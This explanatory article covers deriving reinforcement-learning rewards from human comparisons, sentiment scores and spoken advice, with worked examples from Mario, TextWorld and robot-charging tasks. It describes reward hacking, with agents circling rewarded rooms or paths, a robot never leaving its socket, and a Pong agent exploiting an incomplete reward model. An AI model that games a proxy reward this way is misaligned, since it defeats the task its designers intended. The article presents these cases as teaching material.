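# Deriving reward functions from natural-language feedback and sentiment in reinforcement learning

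## Rewards, human feedback and sentiment scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does. Programmers usually write this rule by hand. For many tasks they cannot write a good one, but they can easily say what they liked or disliked about an attempt, as can people who do not program. Researchers have therefore tried to build reward functions from such comments. The simplest method measures how positive a comment sounds and sets the reward accordingly. More careful methods also identify which step or phrase the comment is about.

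### A robot that has to charge somewhere

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a household robot that must recharge itself in either the living room or the kitchen. The owner prefers the living room, but the robot does not know this.

A state is the situation at one moment, such as the robot being in the hall with a low battery. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as going to the kitchen or plugging itself in. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, since doors can stick and wheels can slip. A horizon sets the number of steps. Together with a reward function, these form a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached the present state.

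A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "from the hall, go to the kitchen; in the kitchen, plug in". Following that policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. (Many methods discount later rewards, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward in an hour.)

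It often helps to describe states and actions by features, which are properties that are either present or absent, and give each one a weight. The reward for a step is then the sum of the weights of the features present. Suppose the owner's weights are +5 for charging in the living room, −5 for charging in the kitchen and −1 for each move between rooms. Going to the living room and plugging in has a return of −1 + 5 = 4, and doing the same in the kitchen has a return of −1 − 5 = −6. An agent that knows the weights can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. In the living room with one step left, plugging in has a return of 5, so moving there from the hall with two steps left has a return of 4, and every other move from the hall has a lower return.

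Three weights are easy to write down, but a reward is harder to specify when it has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and the task is less clearly defined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer can write a simple rule that roughly captures the aim, but the agent will often find behaviour that scores well under the rule and is not what anybody wanted. For example, if the charging robot is rewarded for a high battery reading, its best policy is never to leave the socket.

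### Learning a reward from demonstrations and choices

Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. If the owner steers the robot past a nearby kitchen socket to a more distant one in the living room, the owner presumably puts more weight on the living room than on the extra moves. Many reward functions will fit the same demonstration, so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The method also needs someone who can demonstrate the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

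Comparing two attempts at a task is easier than performing the task. Preference-based learning tries to infer the same hidden reward function as inverse reinforcement learning, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out, but it uses people's choices as evidence. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. People could also call a tie or decline to compare. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict a reward for every step, so that the predicted rewards accounted for the choices.

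The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the summed predicted rewards of clips A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for three steps in clip A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.0 for three steps in clip B. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The training loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the recorded choices, so the choices to which it assigned low probability have the most influence on the adjustments.

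The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two reward sums. Sums of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, so people's choices cannot determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability in the example only from 0.73 to 0.71, but it prevents any predicted probability from exceeding 0.95, so one careless click on an obvious pair distorts the learned reward less.

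The trained network is a reward model that scores the agent's behaviour in place of a person. Three processes run in parallel: an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy to raise the summed predicted reward as the agent acts, people compare some clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, it also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

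Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Comparisons also carry little information. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, put it at one bit per question. Someone who prefers clip A has not revealed which moment was decisive, so the reward model has to infer that from many such choices. Christiano and colleagues tried comparing single moments on the robotics tasks and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results, partly because people take a while to understand what they are looking at. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is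 more favourable to comparisons of single states, arguing that they can be easy to collect and give a richer signal. Its method also accepts whole trajectories, using how likely the current policy is to produce each one in place of summed rewards. The two positions are compatible because a longer clip can provide more information per question but less per frame.

### How a program scores the tone of a sentence

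A comment can hold much more than one bit of information, but a program must convert it to a number to use it as a reward. The most readily available tool for this is sentiment analysis. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a paper on teaching agents by speech, describes sentiment analysis as a way to sort reviews of films, books and products into positive and negative. Many analysers instead give a sentiment score, usually between −1 and +1.

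The simplest sentiment analysers look words up in a list. Sumers and colleagues used one of these, VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed for social media. Hutto and Gilbert collected more than 9,000 candidate words, abbreviations and emoticons and had ten people rate each from −4 to +4. They kept about 7,500, dropping those that came out neutral or on which the raters disagreed widely. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

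Five rules then adjust the values. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "extremely" strengthen them, while "marginally" weakens them. A "but" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. A negation shortly before a word flips the sign of its value and shrinks it. In the version written for NLTK, a toolkit for processing language, the multiplier for negation is −0.74 (Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*). The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total x, then scales it to between −1 and +1 by computing x / √(x² + 15).

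That is little enough to do by hand:

| Sentence | Total of adjusted word values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The book was good. | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| Sentiment analysis has never been good. | 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.41 | −0.34 |
| At least it isn't a horrible book. | −2.5 × −0.74 = 1.85 | 0.43 |
| The start is good, but the end is bad. | 1.9 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.5 = −2.8 | −0.59 |
| but then it breaks | 0 | 0.00 |

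NLTK's *Sample usage for sentiment* lists the same scores for every sentence except the one about the start and the end. That sentence comes from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, who use it to show what a single score leaves out. The score of −0.59 doesn't show that the sentence includes praise, and an agent that applies it to every step will penalize the good start as well as the bad end. The last row is a clear complaint, but VADER has no value for any of its words.

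Sources differ on where neutral VADER scores end. Hutto and Gilbert count anything beyond ±0.05 as positive or negative, while *About the Scoring*, a page of VADER's documentation, gives ±0.5, which would make "The book was good." neutral. The larger figure may well be a misprint. The discrepancy affects methods that sort comments into good and bad before assigning rewards, but not those that use the raw score as the reward.

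VADER's sentiment scores for tweets are about as accurate as a person's. They correlated at 0.881 with the average judgement of twenty raters, compared with 0.888 for an individual human rater, and VADER was better than individual raters at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative. But the raters judged how the tweets sounded, not what the writers wanted done, so these results don't show how well VADER can tell what someone instructing a robot wants.

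The advice "avoid the enemy so you do not die" is good, but it can get a negative sentiment score. In AFINN, another word list, "avoid" has a value of −1. If "enemy" and "die" are each given −2.5 for illustration, the same as "horrible", the "not" changes "die" to +1.85, the total is −1.65 and the score is about −0.39. If a programmer gives the agent that score as a reward each time it avoids an enemy, the agent will learn to stop avoiding enemies.

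Criticism can also receive a positive sentiment score. In a game that Sumers and colleagues built, a teacher told a learner who had just collected some objects, "Top left would have been better". VADER gives this a clearly positive score, about 0.57 before the researchers rescaled it, even though the teacher was criticizing what the learner had done.

Trained classifiers don't need a hand-made word list. A developer collects sentences that people have labelled positive or negative, and a learning algorithm works out which words go with which label. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest such algorithms, estimates how common each word is under each label and combines the evidence as if the words occurred independently of one another. In an NLTK example of a related task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, a Naive Bayes classifier trained on 160 sentences labelled 80% of 40 new ones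 correctly. The weakness of trained classifiers is that they depend on their training examples. Hutto and Gilbert trained several kinds on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces, and in three of the four domains VADER did at least as well as classifiers trained on the same kind of text. The classifiers date from 2014, so the result has little bearing on current language models, but it is still relevant to anyone who wants to train a small classifier on film reviews and use it on what a robot's owner says.

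A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can score a comment without a word list or new labelled examples. The user can ask it for an overall score or, more usefully, ask how the speaker feels about avoiding the enemy, which may differ from how the sentence sounds. The model can also take the circumstances into account. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give it the comment, the trajectory and the positions of nearby landmarks, and ask for a list of particular states with a reward for each. They then train a reward model on these state-level labels. This scoring is harder to check than VADER's. Anyone can look up why VADER gave −0.34, but a language model may give a different number when asked again, and its inner workings are mostly opaque.

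### Three ways to comment on a robot

Sumers and colleagues sorted comments into three forms, drawing on research into how human teachers respond to pupils. A remark to the charging robot can take any of these forms.

"Great job" is evaluative feedback. It judges what the robot did, so the praise applies to the trajectory that just ended.

Imperative feedback names something the robot should have done, as in "You should have gone to the living room." This example contains no word of praise or blame. A listener understands that the living room is good and that the robot is not there, so any positive score must go to an action the robot never took.

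"I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive feedback, which is about what is good or bad in general. The speaker disapproves of a feature, being in the kitchen, and that disapproval also applies on other days and to other trajectories.

A method built for only one kind of comment will misread the others. If a robot treats every comment as a judgment of its last trajectory, then "the living room is great", said while it is charging in the kitchen, becomes a reward for charging in the kitchen. Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies both the sentiment and its target, and Sumers and colleagues use its results to estimate the owner's reward weights by regressing sentiment on features. Other methods divide the work differently, but all of them have to determine what the speaker is evaluating and how good or bad the speaker thinks it is.

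## Sorting spoken advice from warnings in a Mario game

Sentiment analysis can also help an agent without supplying its reward. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, used it to decide whether a sentence tells the agent what to do or what to avoid. Their agent played a version of Mario Bros., in which Mario runs to the right, collects coins, jumps over chasms and avoids enemies. The reward came from the game, and people's comments affected only which actions the agent tried first.

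### Tying an action to an object

Advice like "jump on enemies" is easy for a person to understand, but it leaves out most of what a program needs, such as how close the enemy should be and how fast Mario should be moving. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) had already proposed a method that doesn't need these details in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. Object-focused advice links an action to an object, wherever the object is. If a person advises jumping right for coins, the agent tries jumping right when a coin is above, below or behind Mario, and learns from the game's rewards where this works.

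The agent stores what it finds out as Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. In this agent every type of object has its own table of Q-values, and the state is mainly the object's position relative to Mario. After each action the agent updates the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. Krening and colleagues set them to 0.1 and 0.95. Suppose that jumping right at a coin to the northeast always earns 10 and brings no later rewards. The Q-value rises from 0 to 1, 1.9 and 2.71 over the first three tries, and is about 9.3 after 25. If the coin is to the southwest, the same jump earns nothing and its Q-value stays at 0.

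To make the agent try the advice often enough, the researchers gave the advised action a temporary value far above any reward in the game, +2000 in their example. An action that someone has warned against gets −2000, and one that nobody has mentioned starts at 0. The update rule neither changes nor uses these temporary values, so the ordinary Q-values keep improving meanwhile. Once the agent has followed the advice a fixed number of times in a given state (25 in the paper's illustration), it drops the temporary value and relies on experience.

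The agent also explores by taking random actions, 80% of the time at the start of training and 15% later on. It follows advice only when it is not exploring, so at first it follows advice on about one move in five.

Krening and colleagues work through a case with a coin and an enemy on the screen together. The person has advised walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and has warned against walking left for coins and walking right for enemies. For each action, the agent adds the values for the two objects, then picks the action with the highest total.

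| Action | Coin, at first | Enemy, at first | Total, at first | Coin, learned | Enemy, learned | Total, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2000 | +2000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Walk right | +2000 | −2000 | 0 | 10 | −50 | −40 |
| Walk left | −2000 | 0 | −2000 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Without the warnings, jumping right and walking right would tie at +2000, and the agent might walk into the enemy to get the coin. The warning about enemies breaks the tie. But every warning counts the same in the starting values, however serious the mistake. Walking left past a coin starts out as the worst choice, and the agent learns only from experience that this loses almost no reward, while walking into an enemy loses a lot.

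### What five players said

Five people each played until they were comfortable with the game, including at least one level at each of three difficulties, and then explained it in three ways. For the free-form explanation, a researcher asked them to explain how to play to an imagined listener who knew nothing about Mario. For the structured explanation, the researcher asked for one action per object, on the pattern "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action". The researchers recorded both of these spoken explanations. Finally, participants filled out a written survey that listed the objects, with pictures, and the available actions, with instructions to give one action per object.

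None of the five people gave a distance, a speed or any other number, which supports the case for a method that doesn't need numbers. They did talk about objects, but also about much that the agent couldn't use, including what enemies look like and secret tunnels that this version of the game didn't have. They also left out important information. For example, chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, but nobody said what to do about them in the free-form explanations. Three people did in the structured explanations, and all five did in the survey.

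The structured prompt produced more usable sentences (27 compared with 19) but worse advice. Almost all of it was "jump", and Mario eventually loses the level if he only jumps on the spot. Krening and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of recalling objects while fitting an answer to a pattern. That is plausible, but they didn't measure effort, and everyone gave the three explanations in the same order, so boredom or practice could also have contributed.

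### When good advice sounds bad

The researchers treated sentences with positive or neutral sentiment as advice and those with negative sentiment as warnings. They used a classifier from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), trained on 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with human ratings for every phrase. The classifier follows the grammar of a sentence, joining two parts at a time and rating each combination, so unlike a word list, it can learn how much of the sentence a "not" applies to. It correctly classified film-review sentences as positive or negative 85.4% of the time.

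On Mario players it did much worse, with an accuracy of 56% on free-form speech and 50% on structured speech. Nearly all the trouble came from the negative labels. In free-form speech, only 47% of the sentences that the classifier marked negative were warnings. In structured speech, 84% of the negative marks were wrong. Positive and neutral marks were right 86% and 95% of the time. (The free-form figures don't quite fit together. The classifier marked about half of those sentences negative, so 86% and 47% should average out at about 67%, not 56%.)

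One player said, "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it." This is advice to jump, but the classifier marked it negative, so the agent would start out avoiding the jump that could save Mario. Players often gave reasons such as "to avoid it," which mislead the classifier just as "so you do not die" misleads a word list. Mentioning a hazard can be enough to mislead the classifier, which also marked "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative.

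Krening and colleagues fixed this by splitting each negative sentence into clauses and classifying each clause separately. If at least half the clauses were positive or neutral, they relabelled the whole sentence as advice. For example, "If you see a shell shooting at you" is neutral and "jump to avoid it" is negative, so exactly half the clauses qualify and the sentence becomes advice. The sentence about holes also becomes advice, because its first clause is negative and its second is neutral. Accuracy rose from 56% to 83% on free-form speech and from 50% to 86% on structured speech.

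The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because only 4 of the 44 structured sentences were warnings, and a program that called every sentence advice would have been right 91% of the time. After the repair, three structured sentences were still marked negative and only one of them was a warning, so at least three of the four warnings had been labeled advice. The rule makes this likely, because it can turn a warning into advice but never the reverse. For example, "When you reach the edge, do not walk right" has one harmless clause and one negative one, so the rule would treat it as advice to walk off the edge. The repair did better on free-form speech, where every sentence that stayed negative was a warning.

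A mistake in either direction is temporary, because the agent eventually drops the advice. Krening and colleagues therefore argue that misclassification is not disastrous, and that learning early what not to do can even be useful. This is reasonable in a game but would be less reassuring in a household robot, which might act 25 times, for every position of the object, on a warning it mistook for advice.

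Robots still have trouble with instructions about what not to do, though for a different reason. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After training on affirmative instructions only, it succeeded on 2.60% of simulated tasks with instructions like "place any food except the chips on the plate". Such models tend to act on the object named in the instruction and miss the exclusion. The researchers added small trainable layers and paired each negated instruction with affirmative ones that satisfy it, such as placing the hamburger, and success rose to 88.45%. Their training data thus showed which actions a prohibition still allows, whereas a warning in the Mario system lowers the value of one action and doesn't indicate what to do instead.

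### Whether to retrain the classifier on the game

Another possible repair is to retrain the classifier on language about Mario. Krening and colleagues give arguments for and against this. Talk about the game often mentions killing, fireballs and impalement, which sound bad in ordinary English but are routine for a player. If only the agent's performance matters, the training data should resemble the language the agent will receive.

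They worry that this makes people adapt to the algorithm, when the algorithm should adapt to people. People explaining a game don't keep to its special vocabulary, and someone trained to use the right terms is no longer teaching naturally. The ordinary associations of words also carry information. For example, "The monster is chasing me" is negative, while "the boy is chasing me" is neutral.

This is a good argument against training on a short list of commands. It is weaker against training on many people's unscripted explanations of the game, which would widen the classifier's vocabulary without restricting anyone's speech. The choice of labels probably matters more than vocabulary. Even to a Mario player, "jump to avoid it" may well sound unfavourable, so it would be more useful to label the training sentences as advice or warnings than by how favourable they sound.

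### What the agent learned

The researchers trained a separate agent on each participant's survey answers for the learning tests. The survey had already matched every object to one of the game's actions, so these agents needed neither the sentiment classifier nor a program to translate phrases such as "get the coin" into key presses. No agent in the study learned from the recorded speech. The tests therefore measure how well object-focused advice works once someone has put it into a form the agent can use. The 2016 paper, which has no sentiment filter, reports the same main results.

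Advice helped from the start of training. After 400 attempts, Mario fell into chasms about 16% of the time with the best participant's advice and 34% of the time with no advice. The researchers chose the best advice based on the trained agents' performance, so 16% is the best of five results, not what a typical person's advice would achieve. Even the best agent was limited because its state description left out Mario's speed and whether he was in the air. It couldn't tell whether Mario was running or walking, although a jump that clears a chasm at a run may fail at a walk.

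The agent also learned in which situations advice applied. One piece of advice was to jump quickly to the right on meeting a Goomba, a common walking enemy. The agent learned to value this move when the Goomba was a medium distance to Mario's right, and to avoid it when the Goomba was directly overhead, because Mario would hit his head on it and get hurt.

To test hostile advice, the researchers wrote some themselves, choosing actions they expected to earn the least reward, such as standing still while an enemy approaches. The agent recovered quickly and eventually fell into chasms as often as an agent with no advice. Mediocre advice could take longer to overcome. When a coin is to Mario's northeast, for example, a harmful action soon gets a negative Q-value, so almost any other action looks better. A mediocre action gets a small positive value that few alternatives beat, so the agent may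 take a long time to find a better one.

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, ran a modern version of this test with a language model as the adviser. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a set of rules for a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. The agent followed the rules on some moves, and less often as training went on. The researchers then replaced one or two of the skills in the rules with random actions, which is milder than hostile advice. When they trained the agent's starting Q-values on the actions the rules chose, its returns began high, collapsed to near zero and only partly recovered. They avoided the collapse by giving all actions in a state the same starting value, based on how well attempts usually went from that state. With one faulty skill, most agents then reached a return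 of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps, while an agent with no advice stayed near zero. Krening and colleagues' temporary values offer similar protection because they are separate from the ordinary Q-values, so the agent has nothing to unlearn when it drops them.

Adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the reward in the Mario game. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other results, because the published comparison covers only coins and one participant, and the survey had not asked for warnings. The version with warnings also summed values across all the objects on the screen, while the version without them considered each object separately, so some of the gain may come from the summing.

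In the follow-up, *Newtonian Action Advice*, 24 people trained agents by talking to them. One agent learned from spoken praise and criticism, such as "That's great" and "You're wasting time", which the same sentiment classifier sorted into positive and negative. The other agent took advice, but only as the four words "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the classifier did not have to separate advice from warnings. People found the second agent less frustrating to teach and rated it as more intelligent. It also earned more reward after less training.

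## Adding a sentiment bonus to the score of a text game

In *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Deshpande and Fleisig (2020) added a sentiment score to the reward, whereas Krening and colleagues used sentiment only to sort advice from warnings. Their agent played text games, in which the player types commands such as "go east" and reads a description of what happens. Nobody comments on the agent's play in these games, so Deshpande and Fleisig scored the game's descriptions. They hoped that pleasant descriptions would tend to indicate progress and unpleasant ones would tend to indicate trouble.

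### Long stretches without a reward

In TextWorld's *The Cooking Game*, the player has to find the kitchen, read a cookbook, fetch the ingredients, prepare the meal and eat it. In Microsoft's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition*, an agent playing this game earned a point for each ingredient it picked up, for each one it prepared correctly, for completing the recipe and for eating the meal. It could issue up to 100 commands per attempt.

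Rewards like these are sparse, meaning that most actions earn nothing. Deshpande and Fleisig note that even a perfect player of a typical text game may type 10 to 20 commands before the score changes. An untrained agent types commands more or less at random, so it may never reach a reward. If it does, it still has to work out which earlier commands mattered. A dense reward, which arrives at nearly every step, could let it start learning much sooner.

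The descriptions in text games often contain hints that come with no change in score. In Fatal Island, for example, a player who jumps into a river breaks both ankles. In Zork, a gloomy forest has sunlight to the east, which suggests a direction to explore.

Denser rewards don't always help, even when they are accurate. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on simple TextWorld games and varied how often the game gave rewards. Before training, the model succeeded 29% of the time. After training with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, it succeeded 41% of the time when rewards came about every ten steps, 29% when they came about every three, and 58% when they came at nearly every step. With another algorithm, RLOO, the figures were 35%, 55% and 55%.

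### Five ways to score a description

Deshpande and Fleisig computed the reward for each step as

total reward = game reward + scale × polarity

They call the sentiment score polarity, and it ranges from −1 to +1. They multiplied it by a scale of 0.1, chosen after trying several values between 0 and 1. They also counted any polarity between −0.7 and 0.7 as zero, because a classifier is least reliable when it is unsure. A description with a polarity of 0.9 therefore adds 0.09 to the reward, one at −0.8 subtracts 0.08, and one at 0.6 adds nothing.

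The researchers compared five sentiment classifiers. Two used naive Bayes. One of these was TextBlob, which had already been trained on film reviews, and the researchers trained the other on game transcripts. The remaining three were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that developers can adapt to a task with labelled examples. The researchers adapted one to film reviews, one to game transcripts and one to players' chat.

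The transcripts came from 524 wins, which followed published walkthroughs, and 524 losses, in which an agent typed random commands. A classifier trained on these learns to distinguish the text of well-played games from the text of random play, whatever the tone. Its output is closer to an estimate of the chance of winning than to sentiment in the usual sense.

The chat came from ClubFloyd, a website with transcripts of people playing text games together and making remarks like "nice!" and "yay!" as they play. BERT learned to predict from a game's description whether the players' remarks would be positive. Nobody watched the agent play, so its bonus was based on BERT's prediction of how people would react.

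It is unclear how accurate these classifiers were. Deshpande and Fleisig report two F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds. Their text gives 0.898 for the transcripts and 0.751 for the chat, but their table reverses them. The table may well be right. The transcript classifier gave an average positive score of 0.73 on wins and 0.15 on losses. If those were the shares of descriptions it labeled positive, its F1 score would be about 0.78, much closer to 0.751 than to 0.898.

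### Scores on ten games

The researchers trained each agent for 20 rounds on ten TextWorld games. The scores below leave out the sentiment bonus, so they measure only success at the game. In the last column, the agent received no reward from the game until it finished.

| Source of the bonus | Best score | Total over 20 rounds | Best score, final reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 3.0 | 24.7 | 0.2 |
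| Film reviews, naive Bayes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Game transcripts, naive Bayes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 4.1 | 32.1 | 0.2 |
| Game transcripts, BERT | 5.0 | 33.0 | 0.2 |
| Players' chat, BERT | 3.0 | 23.7 | not reported |

BERT trained on transcripts did best, which is expected because the transcripts resemble the games. Training on film reviews also helped, which is more surprising because reviews have little to do with the games' recipes and locked doors.

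The naive Bayes bonuses lowered the best score from 3.0 to 0.3, so the agent lost nearly everything that the game's own rewards would have taught it. Deshpande and Fleisig write only that these bonuses did not improve performance. The training text can't fully explain the drop, because BERT also learned from transcripts and the agent scored 5.0 with it.

The results in the last column most undermine the original idea, because the bonus was meant to help when rewards were sparse, and no bonus made a noticeable difference when they were sparsest. Deshpande and Fleisig blame noise in the sentiment scores, whereas the game's intermediate rewards come straight from the game engine. But noise can't explain why the agent with no bonus also failed. It seems a good bonus can speed up an agent that is already learning, but can't replace the rewards it needs to start learning.

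Even the gains are uncertain. The scores come from the same ten games on which the agents trained, so they don't measure how well the agents would do with new recipes and houses. The researchers report no repeated runs, although the same algorithm can do much better or worse depending on its random starting point. The best score is also the highest of 20 rounds, which favors agents whose scores vary widely. The difference between 3.0 and 4.1 could easily be luck, though the drop to 0.3 is harder to attribute to chance.

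Language models can now play these games without any such training. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading models score 100% on TextWorld cooking games. Games written for human players, including Zork, are harder. On these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 24.9% of the available points within 100 commands and 66.9% within 500. The 2020 experiment is therefore useful as evidence about sentiment as a reward, not as a way to win text games.

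### Cheerful players who lose

Deshpande and Fleisig expected players to chat more happily in games they went on to win, and expected this link to be strongest near the end. They found only a tiny link, and it was weaker near the end. Over the last 100 turns, the average positive score of the chat was 0.733 in wins and 0.693 in losses, and the score's correlation with winning was about 0.09. Over the last five turns, the correlation was only 0.05.

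These correlations are statistically significant because the dataset is large, but a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who won. An agent trained on the mood of such chat would learn very little about whether it was winning. People can enjoy a game they are losing, and they talk about other things. After one win, a player wrote, "I liked the Randa bit at the end", which praises the story, not the play. The same problem arises when developers use people's replies to a chat system as a reward.

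Deshpande and Fleisig suggest that the chat-trained bonus failed to help because the ClubFloyd games differed from the TextWorld ones. They may be right, but the weak correlation alone would be enough to explain the failure. Despite the averages, a single "nice!" right after a clever move could still be useful evidence about that move. To use it, a program would have to connect the remark to the move, which it can't do by averaging over the whole chat.

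### A loop of pleasant rooms

A bonus can also go wrong when the sentiment scores are accurate. Suppose a garden, a terrace and a library form a ring, and each has a delightful description with a polarity of 0.9. The kitchen is next to the garden and has a neutral description. Eating the meal there earns 1 point and ends the game. The agent starts in the garden, and the discount γ is 0.95.

If the agent goes to the kitchen and eats, it gets 0 and then 1, which is worth 0.95 after discounting. If it walks round the ring forever, it gets 0.09 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.95) = 1.80, so the best policy is never to eat.

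Lowering the scale only partly solves the problem. At a scale of 1, the ring is worth 18, while at 0.05 it is worth 0.90, slightly less than eating. But if γ is 0.99, which gives future rewards more weight, the ring is worth more than eating at any scale above about 0.011. A safe scale for one game may be far too large for another. Deshpande and Fleisig chose 0.1 because a larger bonus could let the agent collect enough reward without reaching the goal, and they observed that large values did draw agents away from it.

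Researchers have seen agents circle like this in practice. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. A language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

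Wang and colleagues also varied the scale of a different bonus, one for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small version of the same task, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without any bonus, which left almost no room for improvement. With the bonus, they succeeded 100% of the time at a scale of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5.

### A bonus the agent has to give back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add a bonus without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move:

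bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

This is potential-based reward shaping. The agent gains something by entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over an attempt of T steps, nearly everything cancels, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first term vanishes if the potential is zero whenever the game ends, or if the attempt goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. This leaves only −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies can't change.

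In the example, suppose each pleasant room has a potential of 0.09, and the kitchen and the end of the game have a potential of 0. Moving from one pleasant room to the next now gives a bonus of 0.95 × 0.09 − 0.09 = −0.0045, and moving from the garden to the kitchen gives a bonus of −0.09.

| Policy | Game reward only | With sentiment bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and eat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
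| Walk round the ring forever | 0 | 1.80 | −0.09 |

The potential-based bonus lowers both returns by exactly 0.09, so the return for eating is still 0.95 higher. The sentiment bonus doesn't change both returns equally because it is never subtracted later. Its total depends on how many pleasant descriptions the agent reads, which differs from one policy to another. Deshpande and Fleisig mention that shaping rewards need a potential function to avoid loops, but their formula doesn't use one.

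Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that other kinds can still be safe under extra assumptions. The paper also describes ways to correct an arbitrary bonus, such as subtracting the full amount before the attempt ends. A sentiment bonus may also do no damage in a game without profitable loops, but the designer would have to know in advance that the game has none.

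In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) had already built a potential-based bonus from language. They gave an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". A neural network estimated the probability that the agent's actions so far matched the instruction, and the potential was that probability minus the probability that they didn't. Over 15 tasks, agents with the bonus completed an average of 1,529 attempts in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one. This is stronger evidence than the TextWorld scores, because the researchers ran the training ten times for each of three descriptions of every task. But the bonus depended on whether the agent was following instructions,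 so the result doesn't show that sentiment would work as well.

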